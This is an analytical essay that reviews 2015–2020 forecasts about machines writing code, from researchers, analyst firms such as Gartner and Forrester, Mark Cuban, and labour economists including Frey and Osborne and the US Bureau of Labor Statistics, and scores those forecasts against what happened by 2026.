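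Justin Gottschlich, who led Intel's research on automated programming, said in a 2019 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, that existing methods might be restricted to programs of about a hundred instructions. He thought the missing piece was an "abstract semantic graph", a diagram-like structure that would represent the programmer's intent separately from the code. Nobody knew how to build one, but he believed that once somebody did, machines would write programs of thousands of lines, and potentially millions.

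Language models got past the length limit without such a graph because they write a program from beginning to end instead of searching through all possible programs. Most of what they write is plausible because they were trained on so much code.

The specialists were partly right, because search came back in another form. AlphaCode and Codex both did best by generating many programs and keeping those that passed tests, so a mechanical procedure still checked what a neural network proposed. But DeepCoder's network only predicted which building blocks a program would contain, whereas AlphaCode's wrote the entire program, including the details, which Solar-Lezama had described as the part that networks were bad at.

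Many specialists also expected the users to be people who don't program, whereas Copilot, the first big success, was a product for programmers. Marc Brockschmidt, one of DeepCoder's designers, said in Nextgov's *Microsoft's AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It* (2017) that his team was aiming at people who "can't or don't want to code". In Communications of the ACM's *Software Synthesis Learns By Example*, from early 2017, he gave automating actions in files or a web browser as a realistic goal. Flash Fill had already succeeded with such users. In *Search-based Program Synthesis*, however, Alur, Singh and colleagues had programmers in mind and called synthesis a promising tool for future programming environments.

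### Neural networks in place of code

Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, argued in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0* that neural networks would replace much of the code that people write. Developers would collect examples of the desired behaviour and train a network on them instead of writing instructions, and the trained network's parameters would be the program.

Karpathy has since edited the essay. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (13 November 2017) quotes an early passage, missing from the current version, in which many "programmers of tomorrow" collect, clean and label data rather than maintain complex software or write intricate programs. The forecast can't be scored in either version because "tomorrow" isn't a deadline.

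*Spaces of programs and synthesis* (dmurfet, 2018) collects similar statements from that period. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that people were building "a new kind of software" out of trainable blocks. Erik Meijer, a director of engineering at Facebook, said the future of programming was differentiable programming, in which training can improve the parts of a program by small adjustments.

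Karpathy's strongest examples were fields where neural networks had already replaced conventional code, such as image recognition, speech and the game of Go. They have not replaced it in most other software. Trencseni (2025), reviewing Karpathy's ideas in *Karpathy*, judged that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on conventional code, but that language models now help to write nearly all of it.

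Karpathy's essay was more accurate about which tasks would suit neural networks. He expected them to outperform hand-written programs wherever the right program isn't obvious but a computer can easily and repeatedly measure how well a candidate performs. He had in mind tasks like classifying images, but writing code also fits this description because tests can check the result.

### "No matter how much data"

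François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made the boldest negative prediction. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras Blog in May 2017, he wrote that nobody could train a deep-learning model to read a product description and produce the code for it, even with hundreds of thousands or millions of descriptions paired with code written by engineers. He said that programming and anything else that required reasoning was out of reach for deep-learning models "no matter how much data you throw ...".

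He argued that a deep network is a chain of smooth transformations that turns one set of numbers into another. It works when the relation between input and output is smooth and the training examples cover it densely, but it fails on inputs that differ much from those examples. He thought most programs don't correspond to any smooth transformation that a network of practical size could learn, so more layers and more data would help only superficially.

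Codex, a deep network trained on a very large amount of code, contradicted the conclusion four years later. The case of a complete product is less clear, because by 2026 models could do many tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, which is enough to build a small product but far less than a team of engineers builds in a year.

Codex contradicts Chollet's claim about programming in general, even though he wrote about "current" techniques. It was trained mostly to predict text, and its main advantages over earlier networks were the size and data that Chollet had dismissed. His defenders could fairly say that the systems of 2025 and 2026 are different, because they reason at length, run their own code and learn from the results.

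The argument probably failed because a language model can write a program in many steps, processing everything written so far before it adds each fragment. The network's transformation is smooth, but the loop that repeats it is not, and the growing text works as a memory. Chollet had considered recurrent networks slightly less limited than other networks because they also run in a loop, processing their input step by step, but he still called them "extremely limited". Public code also turned out to cover everyday programming tasks very densely.

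He was right about a weakness, however. Codex had trouble with chains of simple text operations, as one would expect of a system that does well only near its training examples.

In Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning*, Chollet predicted that program synthesis would attract new interest "in the next few years". It did, and one machine-learning conference in 2018 had 14 papers on the subject. He expected the most useful systems to be networks that combined built-in programming elements, such as loops and lists, through search and stored them in a shared library for reuse. He thought this would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code", but generating source code directly is what worked. He had warned readers that the post was completely speculative.

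Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were sceptical for related reasons. According to InfoQ's summary of their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), they argued that AI needed an approach other than deep learning, with a large body of symbolic knowledge about the world, some of it built in from the start. They made this claim about AI in general, without predicting when machines would write code, so Codex neither confirms nor refutes it. At most, Codex makes it less plausible that automating programming in particular required symbolic knowledge.

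### Learning from public code

The researchers who came closest to the eventual method studied what they called "big code". Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich trained statistical models on programs from GitHub. Their online service JS Nice guessed meaningful names for variables in JavaScript code after a compression tool had shortened the originals to single letters. By early 2017 it had attracted about 200,000 users. Similar models could complete a half-written program or suggest repairs. Vechev told Communications of the ACM that such tools could have "a tremendous impact" on software and AI, but gave no date.

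Gottschlich and colleagues also saw the value of public code, calling GitHub and the software embedded in web pages the "raw material" for most of what was to come. They asked who would own the copyright in code from a model trained on copyrighted programs. But they thought that most of what helps people learn to program, such as textbooks, tutorials and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, was unsuitable for methods that need a lot of data, like deep learning.

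The growth of neural networks also made automated programming hard to forecast. Gottschlich and colleagues wrote in 2018 that networks with a million parameters were becoming standard. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

In an August 2020 talk, Gottschlich (2020) was still worried about the lack of labels. There was plenty of code, but very little of it came with a description of what it meant. Language models don't need labels, because they learn by predicting the next fragment of a text, and the text already contains the answer. Textbooks and forum posts are then as useful as code, and models learn from them how people describe what programs do.

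The specialists knew about the data and knew that networks could learn from it, but none of the statements from 2016 to 2019 describes one very large model that learns to program by predicting text.

| Statement | Expected method | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and colleagues, July 2016: an agent should win programming contests | None given | Achieved with language models that reason at length |
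| Vechev in Communications of the ACM, early 2017: large impact on software | Statistical models of public code | Large impact, through much bigger models of code and text |
| Chollet on the Keras Blog, May 2017: deep learning can't learn to program | Search, and networks with built-in loops and lists | Wrong for short functions by July 2021 |
| Karpathy in *Software 2.0*, November 2017: networks replace much handwritten code | Training networks on examples of the desired behaviour | True of images and speech, not of most software |
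| Billings and colleagues, December 2017: machines write most code by 2040 | Code generators, machine learning and language processing | Already true at Google, and close for the industry |
| Gottschlich and colleagues, March 2018: everyone will be able to program | Networks that guide search, with formal proofs | Partly true, through language models |
| Solar-Lezama in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, June 2019: tools that complement programmers | A network for the outline, search for the details | Such tools are common, but the network writes the details too |

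Only the Oak Ridge prediction has a deadline. The others are useful as evidence of what specialists expected, but they can't be scored.

### Good timing, wrong reason

Gottschlich ended his August 2020 talk by saying that "we are on the verge of a revolutionary shift". His timing was good, since Codex came out 11 months later. But he expected the shift to come from combining approximate methods, such as machine learning, with precise ones, such as formal proof. His slides discuss new ways to represent the structure of code, an image-processing language called Halide, and the need for better hardware. The text of his slides doesn't mention GPT-3, which had been out for two months and could already write simple code.

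It's hard to know how much credit Gottschlich should get. "On the verge" has no deadline, and people who work on a technology often believe its moment has come. Chollet had thought in 2017 that program synthesis might be "about to take off in a big way", and Gottschlich had already spoken of an inflection point in 2019. If specialists announce a turning point every year or two, one announcement will come just before the real turning point.

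A wrong mechanism also makes a forecaster update in the wrong direction. Suppose somebody had predicted in 2019 that machines would write thousand-line programs by 2025, because researchers would work out Gottschlich's semantic graph by 2021. The date would have looked reasonable throughout. But at the end of 2021 she would have had reason to postpone it because researchers hadn't worked out the graph, even though the arrival of Codex a few months earlier was a much better reason to bring it forward.

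The Oak Ridge paper has a related weakness. Billings and colleagues named several of the right tools, including machine learning, ordinary language and autocomplete, but they didn't measure how fast any of them was improving. They gave no reason why these tools pointed to 2040 rather than 2030 or 2050.

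## What did company leaders and industry analysts predict?

Companies pay analyst firms for advice on what technology to buy and when, so these firms often gave dates when the specialists did not. Gartner and Forrester, two of the best known, both made dated forecasts about tools that help write software. Executives made bolder predictions, but most of the famous ones have no deadline.

### AI co-developers by 2022

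In October 2018, Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2022 "at least 40 percent of new application development projects" would have AI co-developers on their team. Gartner didn't define "co-developer" in the press release, saying only that AI would automate various data science, development and testing functions.

Gartner had already made the same forecast in more detail in *Predicts 2018: Application Development*. According to Alpha Software's *Artificial Intelligence & App Development Services Will Help Fill Talent Gap*, Gartner expected co-developers to start with infrastructure and other "plumbing", then gradually become "peer reviewers and experts in specialized development tasks".

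Gartner seems to have expected AI to test code before writing it. Campus Technology's *Gartner* (2018) reports that Gartner analyst David Cearley saw automated testing tools already entering the industry, with AI code generation to follow "eventually". But Gartner probably didn't count testing tools as co-developers, because it forecast the two separately. Health Data Management's *7 top software development trends* lists one forecast that 40% of projects would have virtual co-developers by 2022, and another that 40% would have AI tools that build, maintain and run tests.

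By 2022 developers had several AI tools. Copilot went on general sale that June. Forrester's *Prepare For AI That Learns To Code Your Enterprise Applications (Part 1)* describes Google's TF-Coder, which helped people write code for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and an Intel bot that found similar pieces of code so developers could choose the most efficient. None of these tools could take on a task and finish it on its own. Even in October 2023, the best language model solved only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, the test built from real bug reports.

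It is hard to say how many projects used such tools because surveys counted engineers or organisations instead. Gartner (2024) put the share of enterprise software engineers using AI code assistants at less than 10% in early 2023. Gartner (2023) put use of machine-learning coding tools at less than 5% in November 2023. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that nobody knew the share very precisely.

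The figures for organisations are much higher. Gartner's survey of 598 people in the third quarter of 2023 found that 63% of organisations were piloting or deploying code assistants or had already deployed them. *Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2024* (Baker and Khandabattu, 2023) reported a webinar poll in which 12% of enterprises were using them in production and 27% were piloting them. A company can count as piloting a tool even if only a dozen of its thousand engineers have it.

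A rough calculation links engineers to projects. If a fraction *p* of engineers use an assistant, and chance alone decides which projects they work on, the share of *n*-person projects with at least one user is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 10% of engineers and five people per project, this gives 41%, just enough for Gartner's forecast. With 5% of engineers, it gives 23%. But companies tend to introduce a tool to whole teams at once. If either everyone or no one on each team used the tool, the share of projects using it would equal the share of engineers using it, which was below 10%. Gartner's forecast was therefore right about coding assistants only if nearly every assumption is favorable to it.

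| What counts as an AI co-developer | Best evidence | Was the forecast right for 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI tool used in development, including testing | No survey counted projects | Possibly |
| A coding assistant that at least one team member uses | Under 10% of enterprise engineers in early 2023 | Probably not, but close |
| A coding assistant that most of the team uses | The same figure | No |
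| An AI that completes tasks or reviews work like a colleague | 2% of SWE-bench problems solved in October 2023 | No |

If one user per team is enough for a project to count, Gartner's forecast was probably only a year or two early. Gartner (2025) put use among enterprise engineers at under 14% in early 2024. If those users were spread randomly across five-person teams, at most 53% of projects would have had at least one. Suppose the true share of projects passed 40% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The timing ratio, measured from October 2018, is then 1.2 to 1.5 if "by 2022" meant the end of that year, or 1.6 to 1.9 if it meant the start.

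### Low-code by 2024

Low-code tools let people build applications mostly by arranging ready-made parts on a screen. The user still designs the program piece by piece, so these tools don't fully automate programming, but analysts expected them to replace much of the manual work that full automation would.

ADTmag's *Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover* (2019) quotes Gartner's forecast that by 2024 low-code would be "responsible for more than 65 percent of application development activity". Gartner also expected three-quarters of large enterprises to be using at least four low-code tools by then.

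"Development activity" could mean hours worked, applications finished or money spent, and no survey from 2024 measured its low-code share in any of these ways. The closest figures are Gartner's own 2024 estimates that 10% of software development organisations used enterprise low-code platforms as their main internal platform, and that 15% of businesses used them for mission-critical applications. These estimates leave out much of what office workers build for themselves, so they don't disprove the 65% figure, but they make it look unlikely.

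Gartner's deadlines also kept moving. InformationWeek's *Can AI Lead the Way in Low Code/No Code App Development?* reports a later Gartner forecast that 70% of new enterprise applications would use low-code or no-code tools by 2025, up from less than 25% in 2020. The forecast about four tools per enterprise had also moved to 2025. Collab365's *5 Reasons Low-Code Will Dominate 75% of App Dev* quotes another Gartner forecast, of 75% of new development by 2026. Because each version measures something slightly different, it is hard to tell whether Gartner was correcting an error or making a new forecast.

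Low-code companies have been less cautious about declaring success. Ninox's *Gartner called it* cites a 2024 KPMG study in which 81% of companies regarded low-code as a core part of their strategy, but those companies could still be writing most of their software by hand.

### Forrester's TuringBots

In late 2016, Forrester analyst Diego Lo Giudice wrote in the firm's *Developers* that an AI able to turn a business requirement in ordinary language into code was "still science fiction". In the short term, he expected AI to make developers more productive rather than redundant.

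His predictions were much bolder by September 2020, when Forrester advertised a webinar by Lo Giudice and Gualtieri (2020), *The Future Of Software Development: How AI Will Automate 70% Of Software Development*. They predicted that software development would be "unrecognizable" in less than five years. Within ten, they said, developers would work with "TuringBots", Forrester's name for software that writes software, and have powers like those of Steve Austin, the bionic hero of a 1970s television series.

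The 70% figure has no deadline. It may come from Forrester's *Prepare For AI That Learns To Code Your Enterprise Applications (Part 2)*, which estimated that about 70% of development work is "glue code and wiring things together". "Unrecognizable" is also hard to check. By September 2025, AI was writing about half of Google's new code, but in METR's trial earlier that year, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

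If Copilot counts, as Forrester decided it did, the prediction about bots beside developers was far too cautious. Copilot's preview opened nine months after the webinar, which gives a timing ratio of 0.08. But "within ten years" may have been an outer limit, as with the Oak Ridge forecast for 2040.

When the webinar's audience voted on the same subject, 28% thought companies would adopt TuringBots within three years, 68% thought it would take much longer, and 4% found the idea absurd, according to Forrester's *Prepare For AI That Learns To Code Your Enterprise Applications (Part 3)*. After Copilot appeared, Lo Giudice wrote, "I was with the more cautious group, but I was wrong." The three years ended in September 2023. Gartner found that 63% of organisations were at least trying code assistants that quarter, so the 28% were right if a trial counts as adoption.

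In 2023 Forrester said it had originally expected TuringBots to take five to ten years to have a concrete effect on the market, and now expected two to four. The revision may be smaller than it sounds, because two to four years from 2023 is 2025 to 2027, which falls within the original range of 2025 to 2030 (five to ten years from 2020). But Forrester also said it was already seeing benefits. If those count as the concrete effect, the timing ratio for the original forecast is about 0.3 to 0.6.

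Gartner's forecast looks too early and Forrester's too late partly because they set different standards for success. Gartner's forecast required 40% of new projects to have an AI co-developer, while Forrester's required only some visible effect.

### Mark Cuban's moving deadline

The investor Mark Cuban warned in a February 2017 Bloomberg interview that a programmer "might be out of work in five years" because computers would learn to write software better than people can. This is the most quoted prediction about programmers' jobs. Ohio State's *Mark Cuban Says This Will Be the No.1 Job Skill* (2017) quotes it.

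If he meant programmers in general, he was wrong. The five years ended in February 2022, before Copilot went on general sale, and a year later fewer than one in ten enterprise engineers used an AI assistant. The timing ratio is already almost 2 and still rising. If he meant that some programmers might lose their jobs, the prediction could not have been wrong, because some programmers lose their jobs every year.

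In the same interview, quoted in Business Insider's *CUBAN* (2017), he expected liberal arts majors to be in greater demand in ten years than programming majors "were". Because of the past tense, the prediction compares demand for liberal arts graduates in 2027 with demand for programmers around 2017, so it could come true by its deadline of February 2027 even if programmers remained in greater demand. SMU (2018) quotes a different version from that year, that a philosophy degree would be "worth more than a traditional programming degree" in ten years. It compares the two degrees at the same time, but "worth" could refer to starting pay, lifetime earnings or something less tangible.

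By May 2019, the forecast had lengthened from five years to twenty, moving the deadline from 2022 to 2039 in a little over two years. *Mark Cuban says AI will reduce the demand for computer science degrees* (2019) quotes Cuban as saying that in twenty years, "if you are a coder, you might be out of a job".

In 2024 Cuban recalled that people had "crushed" him for saying that AI would replace entry-level programmers, as Benzinga reported. That claim is easier to defend than his 2017 predictions, which weren't limited to entry-level programmers in the passages that Ohio State and Business Insider quoted. In February 2026 he thought fears that AI would wipe out whole careers might be overblown for now, according to *Mark Cuban says AI won’t take your job anytime soon* (Fore, 2026).

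### Slogans without a date

Chris Wanstrath, then chief executive of GitHub, told programmers in October 2017 that "the future of coding is no coding at all". He thought people would someday create software by speaking to a computer, according to Business Insider's *The CEO of GitHub, which caters to coders, thinks automation will bring...*. GitHub announced no large automation project that day, but it opened the Copilot preview less than four years later.

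He gave no date, and Copilot began as a tool for people who were still typing code, so he didn't clearly predict it. Levine and Wanstrath (2018) returned to the subject in *The End (and Beginning) of Programming*, asking where the next 100 million developers would come from. They thought these developers would come from a change in what counts as programming, a prediction so broad that almost any outcome would fit it.

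In May 2017, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, "Software is eating the world, but AI is going to eat software." He was talking about putting AI into software, such as programs that read medical scans or drive cars, not forecasting that machines would write programs. In the original interview, MIT Technology Review's *Nvidia CEO* (2017), he had just observed that "very few lines of code" in the world's companies used AI. That week he told investors that AI would "infuse all of software", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO*, which also points out that such enthusiasm helps Nvidia sell chips. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* has since called his line about AI eating software a prophetic statement about the death of software.

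Others were vague about measures as well as dates. Wikibon (2017), another analyst firm, predicted a "keen focus" on automated programming in 2018 but did not say how this would be measured. In the World Economic Forum's *The next AI frontier* (2018), a software company's chief executive wrote that the basic knowledge for "self-writing, self-evolving software exists today". He was arguing for visual no-code tools, and expected IT professionals to stay employed, though in somewhat different jobs.

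### Forecasts of little change

Shawn Drost, who co-founded the programming school Hack Reactor, expected a shortage of software engineers "for the next decade or longer", according to *How AI Is Changing Software Development* in Communications of the ACM. He said this around the end of 2016, so the decade is only now ending. Whether he was right about the shortage depends on how it is defined and on employment figures, but AI's limited use before 2023 suggests he was right about its effects for most of that period.

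Forrester's analysts made a similar but safer forecast in *Predictions 2018*. They expected developers to start using AI in their own work and saw "no sign of demand for developer skills abating". The forecast covered only the next year, so almost any reasonable person would have agreed with it.

Todd Schiller, an engineer at a technology advisory firm, came closest to predicting what happened. In the same Communications of the ACM article as Drost, he said he expected a developer to state what a program should do and the AI to write it, asking questions where the request was ambiguous. Today's coding agents work much like this, though Schiller gave no date either.

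### Was the industry too optimistic?

The dated forecasts don't all err in the same direction.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban, February 2017: programmers might be out of work | February 2022 | Not true of the occupation by December 2026 | At least 1.9 |
| Gartner, October 2018: AI co-developers on 40% of new projects | End of 2022 | Probably 2023 or 2024, if one assistant user per team is enough | About 1.2 to 1.5 |
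| Gartner, August 2019: low-code is over 65% of development activity | 2024 | Probably missed, but not measured | None |
| Lo Giudice and Gualtieri, September 2020: bots beside developers | September 2030 | Copilot preview in June 2021 | 0.08 |
| Forrester, 2020: a concrete effect on the market | 2025 to 2030 | Benefits by 2023, in Forrester's own judgement | About 0.3 to 0.6 |

Cuban was clearly too optimistic about the technology, or too pessimistic about jobs. Forrester was too cautious about tools. The 2016 researchers' forecast about simple Python had a ratio of 0.51 to 0.62 by the two more natural methods, and Gartner's co-developer forecast was closer. These five forecasts are weak evidence about industry as a whole, because they come from only three sources and two of the forecasts are barely measurable.

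Commercial interest probably affects which forecasts people make more than it affects any single number. Gartner defines a strategic trend partly as one that could reach a tipping point within five years, so a technology expected in fifteen years doesn't make the list. Analysts also have to sell their work, and a forecast of little change would be hard to sell. Forrester charged $300 for the webinar, and its *AI Learns To Code Enterprise Applications* lists a price of $1,495 for a report on the same bots. Technology companies then reuse the forecasts. Alpha Software described Gartner's prediction about co-developers and then recommended its own low-code product.

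But some incentives favour later dates. A programming school benefits when people expect a shortage of programmers, and GitHub's business depended on coders, even though Wanstrath wanted to eliminate the typing they did. A financial interest is a reason to check a forecast carefully, but Drost's may still turn out to be right.

Missing probabilities and definitions are a bigger problem for scoring. Gartner wrote that projects "will" have co-developers. Even if "will" meant a 90% probability, the Brier score could be as good as 0.01 under the loosest definition of a co-developer or as bad as 0.81 under the strictest.

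Industry forecasts also look more optimistic than academic ones partly because they predict adoption, which comes after capability. Surveyed researchers estimated when a machine could write simple code, while Gartner predicted how many projects would use AI. For 40% of projects to have AI co-developers by the end of 2022, useful tools had to be available by about 2021. That implied date was excellent, since Copilot's preview opened in June 2021, though Gartner had expected the tools to start with software plumbing and to generate code only "eventually". Researchers surveyed in 2019 still thought machines were ten years away from writing simple Python.

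## What did labour economists predict for programmers?

Labour economists gave figures in their forecasts for programmers and explained how they got them, whereas Mark Cuban gave none when he warned that programmers might lose their jobs. But a forecast about an occupation is harder to check against AI's progress than a forecast about writing quicksort, because employment also changes for reasons unrelated to automation.

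Employment in an occupation depends on two quantities:

employment = work demanded / work done per person

A forecaster in 2016 could have predicted the technology perfectly and still been wrong about whether developer employment would rise or fall, because employment also depends on demand for software. Suppose AI lets each developer do 50% more work. If software becomes cheaper and customers order 65% more of it, employment rises by 10%, because 1.65/1.5 is 1.1. If they order only 20% more, employment falls by 20%.

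### 48% for programmers, 4% for developers

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. The working paper came out in September 2013, before the 2015–2020 period, but the journal version (Frey and Osborne, 2016) appeared online in September 2016 and in print in 2017.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne started with O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt most confident judging and labelled each one automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if existing equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks.

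They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from nine O\*NET scores, which they chose because they thought machines were weak in these areas. Three scores cover manual dexterity, finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two cover originality and fine arts. The other four cover social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. The classifier gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, with similar scores for occupations that have similar features, and converts it into a probability:

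*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*))

Applied to all 702 occupations, it gave very different results for jobs that most people would call "programming".

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Computer systems analysts | 0.65% |
| Database administrators | 3% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Security analysts, web developers and network architects | 21% |
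| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Computer support specialists | 65% |

None of the nine scores measures how hard it is to write code, and none of the 70 labelled occupations was a software job. The gap in risk between programmers and developers must therefore come from differences in dexterity, creativity and social skill, combined with the labels given to other occupations. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, programmers mostly turn developers' designs into instructions for a computer. Developers also work out what users need and design the software. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality and 44 for negotiation, compared with 32 and 30 for high-risk ones, so developers probably scored higher than programmers on both.

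In a similar pair of electronics occupations, Frey and Osborne labelled electrical engineers as not automatable and the drafters who draw up electrical plans as automatable. Programmers, as the official guide describes them, fall somewhere between the two.

The 48% may also reflect a lack of relevant data. Frey and Osborne set up the classifier to give 50% to any occupation whose features are very unlike those of the labelled ones. A probability of 48% corresponds to a hidden score of about −0.08, close to zero, while 4.2% corresponds to about −3.1. Either the labelled occupations gave conflicting evidence about programmers, or they gave little evidence at all. The 48% did not come from anyone studying programming and judging the chance to be about even.

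What Frey and Osborne wrote in the paper was much bolder than their 4.2% estimate. They said that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". They expected algorithms to learn from big databases of code how to write programs that meet a person's specification, and eventually to do it better than human programmers. This was close to how Codex worked eight years later, and closer than what most program-synthesis specialists were describing in 2017. But this argument could not affect the estimate for developers, because none of the nine scores reflects how much public code exists.

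Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The nine features therefore predicted the labels well, but this test can't show whether the labels were right.

Frey and Osborne said high-risk jobs might be automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear. Without a deadline, their probabilities cannot be given a Brier score. With a deadline of 2023, when machines could do neither job in full, the forecast for programmers would score 0.23 and the one for application developers 0.002. If the deadline were 2033 and machines could do both jobs by then, the scores would be 0.27 and 0.92 respectively.

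Other economists made very different estimates for the whole workforce. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) describes a competing study that used an international survey of adults to estimate the automation risk of individual skills. That study found that only 9% of American workers were at high risk.

### What experts thought of the labels

In early 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh asked three larger groups which of Frey and Osborne's 70 labelled occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news article about a poker program. Programmers were not among the 70 occupations, so the survey has no result for them.

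The 48% estimate for programmers was extrapolated from the labels, so disagreement over them bears on it. Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable. The public's average was almost the same, at 36.5, but the AI experts averaged 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. Walsh (2023) wrote in *More than programming?* that the experts considered about 20% fewer jobs automatable, and that this would significantly reduce the number that the classifier put at risk. The effect on the estimate for programmers depends on which labels the experts rejected. If they considered accountants safe, for example, the probability for other office jobs with similar scores would fall too.

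The questions also differed slightly. Frey and Osborne's group judged what existing equipment could do, while Walsh's respondents looked up to 20 years ahead. The longer horizon should have led Walsh's experts to label more occupations as at risk, but they labelled fewer.

Walsh also asked when computers would be able to do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, the median robotics expert by 2065 and the median reader by 2039. People who gave later dates tended to label fewer occupations as at risk. Programming is only one of the many professions these forecasts cover, and the dates are still far off.

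### Exposure to AI

In 2018, economists began to measure exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work overlaps with what AI can do. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of each job's tasks. If many AI patents describe detecting fraud, for example, an occupation that involves detecting fraud gets a higher exposure score.

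Webb tested this method on earlier technologies, which Frey and Osborne had not done. He found that employment and pay later fell in occupations highly exposed to conventional software or industrial robots, and he used the size of those declines to predict the impact of AI. The weakness of this prediction is its assumption that AI will affect exposed workers as earlier technologies did. The overlap in wording between patents and job descriptions doesn't show whether a tool will replace developers or make them more productive. Patents from before 2020 also contained little about language models that write code. Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI* later used Webb's scores to assess the effects across American occupations.

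Two other groups published measures in the same years. Felten, Raj and Seamans built an index of AI's impact on occupations, and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored tasks by their suitability for machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, which uses all three measures, explains that each is based on different assumptions about what AI can do.

Rankings can differ widely as a result. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), published after the forecasting period, lists application developers as the eighth most affected occupation and insurance underwriters among the ten least affected. Frey and Osborne had given developers a 4.2% chance of computerisation and underwriters 99%. The two lists conflict less than they seem to, because AI can affect most of a job without being able to do all of it. Even so, someone choosing between these careers in 2023 would probably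 have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

Exposure scores don't include a date by which AI should affect a job, and many economists who use them expect AI to change which skills employers want rather than cause mass unemployment. A high score for developers would be consistent with either a fall in their employment or a rise in it alongside changes in their daily work.

### The official projections

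Every two years in this period, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published projections, which anyone can check, of employment ten years ahead in more than 800 occupations. Its economists first project employment in each industry. They then estimate each occupation's future share of the industry's workers, allowing for technology, outsourcing and reorganisation, and multiply that share by the industry's projected employment.

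In December 2015 the bureau projected that the number of programmers would fall by 8% between 2014 and 2024, because companies could easily move the work to countries with lower wages. It expected the number of application developers to grow by 18.8%. Thibodeau (2015), in *U.S. expects drop in programming jobs, but gains in IT jobs overall*, explained that developers were harder to replace from abroad because they analyse business needs and work with many people. He reported projected growth of 17% for all software developers.

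The table compares these projections with the newest official counts. The programmer figure is for 2024 and comes from O\*NET OnLine's *Louisiana Employment Trends*, which also gives national data. The developer figure, which excludes testers, is for 2025 and comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

| | 2014 | Projected for 2024 | Newest count | Projected change | Actual change |
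|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 328,600 | 302,200 | 121,200 | −8% | −63% |
| Software developers | 1.11 million | 1.30 million | 1.72 million | +17% | +55% |
| Both together | 1.44 million | 1.60 million | 1.84 million | +11% | +28% |

The bureau correctly predicted the direction of both changes but badly misjudged their size. It expected the country to lose 26,500 programming jobs, but the country lost 207,400, nearly eight times as many.

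Such errors are typical. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the bureau often predicts the direction of change correctly but has underestimated the overall change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, it projected 23% growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553%.

### Programmers who became developers

Some of the people no longer counted as programmers may just have a new job title. The government revised its list of occupations in 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Methods of Projections Evaluation* warns that such revisions can make an occupation's figures hard to compare over time. In 2024 the bureau also wrote that developers were increasingly doing the more skilled programming tasks.

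Adding the two occupations together cancels any movement between them. The combined total still grew by 28% rather than the projected 11%, so changes in job titles alone don't explain the error. Some people may also have moved in from a third occupation, and the combined total doesn't correct for that.

The projection's apparent accuracy also depends on the source of the count. Data USA's *Computer programmers* counts many more people as programmers than the official figures do, with 427,639 in 2018 compared with an official 294,900 in 2016. By 2024 its count had fallen 30% to 297,506, which would make the projection of 302,200 look almost perfect only because the series started so much higher. Both sources show a steep decline.

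### A bigger economy

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumed that total employment would grow by 6.5% from 2014 to 2024, but it grew by 12.9%. The bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the long recovery from the 2008 recession and to growth after the COVID-19 pandemic.

Higher total employment than projected accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the bureau's projection and the newest counts. The bureau projected 1.60 million programmers and developers out of 160.3 million workers, or just under 1.0%. The same share of the 170.0 million people who were actually working in 2024 would be about 1.69 million, roughly 95,000 more than projected. The newest counts add up to 1.84 million, which is 240,000 more than projected, so the other 145,000 or so jobs reflect a larger share of workers in software. The split is approximate because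 the developer count is from a year later.

The bureau's own evaluation supports this. It covers computer and mathematical occupations as a whole and converts the old job categories into the new ones. These occupations made up 2.7% of American jobs in 2014, and the bureau projected 2.9% for 2024. The forecast errors it published imply the actual share was about 3.3%. The projection was better than assuming no change, but it predicted only about a quarter of the rise.

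### How much of this was AI?

AI can't explain most of the fall in the number of programmers, because the fall came too early. *Job Outlook for: Computer Programmers* gives the official count for 2016, five years before Codex, as 294,900, which was already below the bureau's projection for 2024. By 2023 the count had fallen to 139,400, so about nine-tenths of the decline since 2014 happened while few engineers used AI coding assistants.

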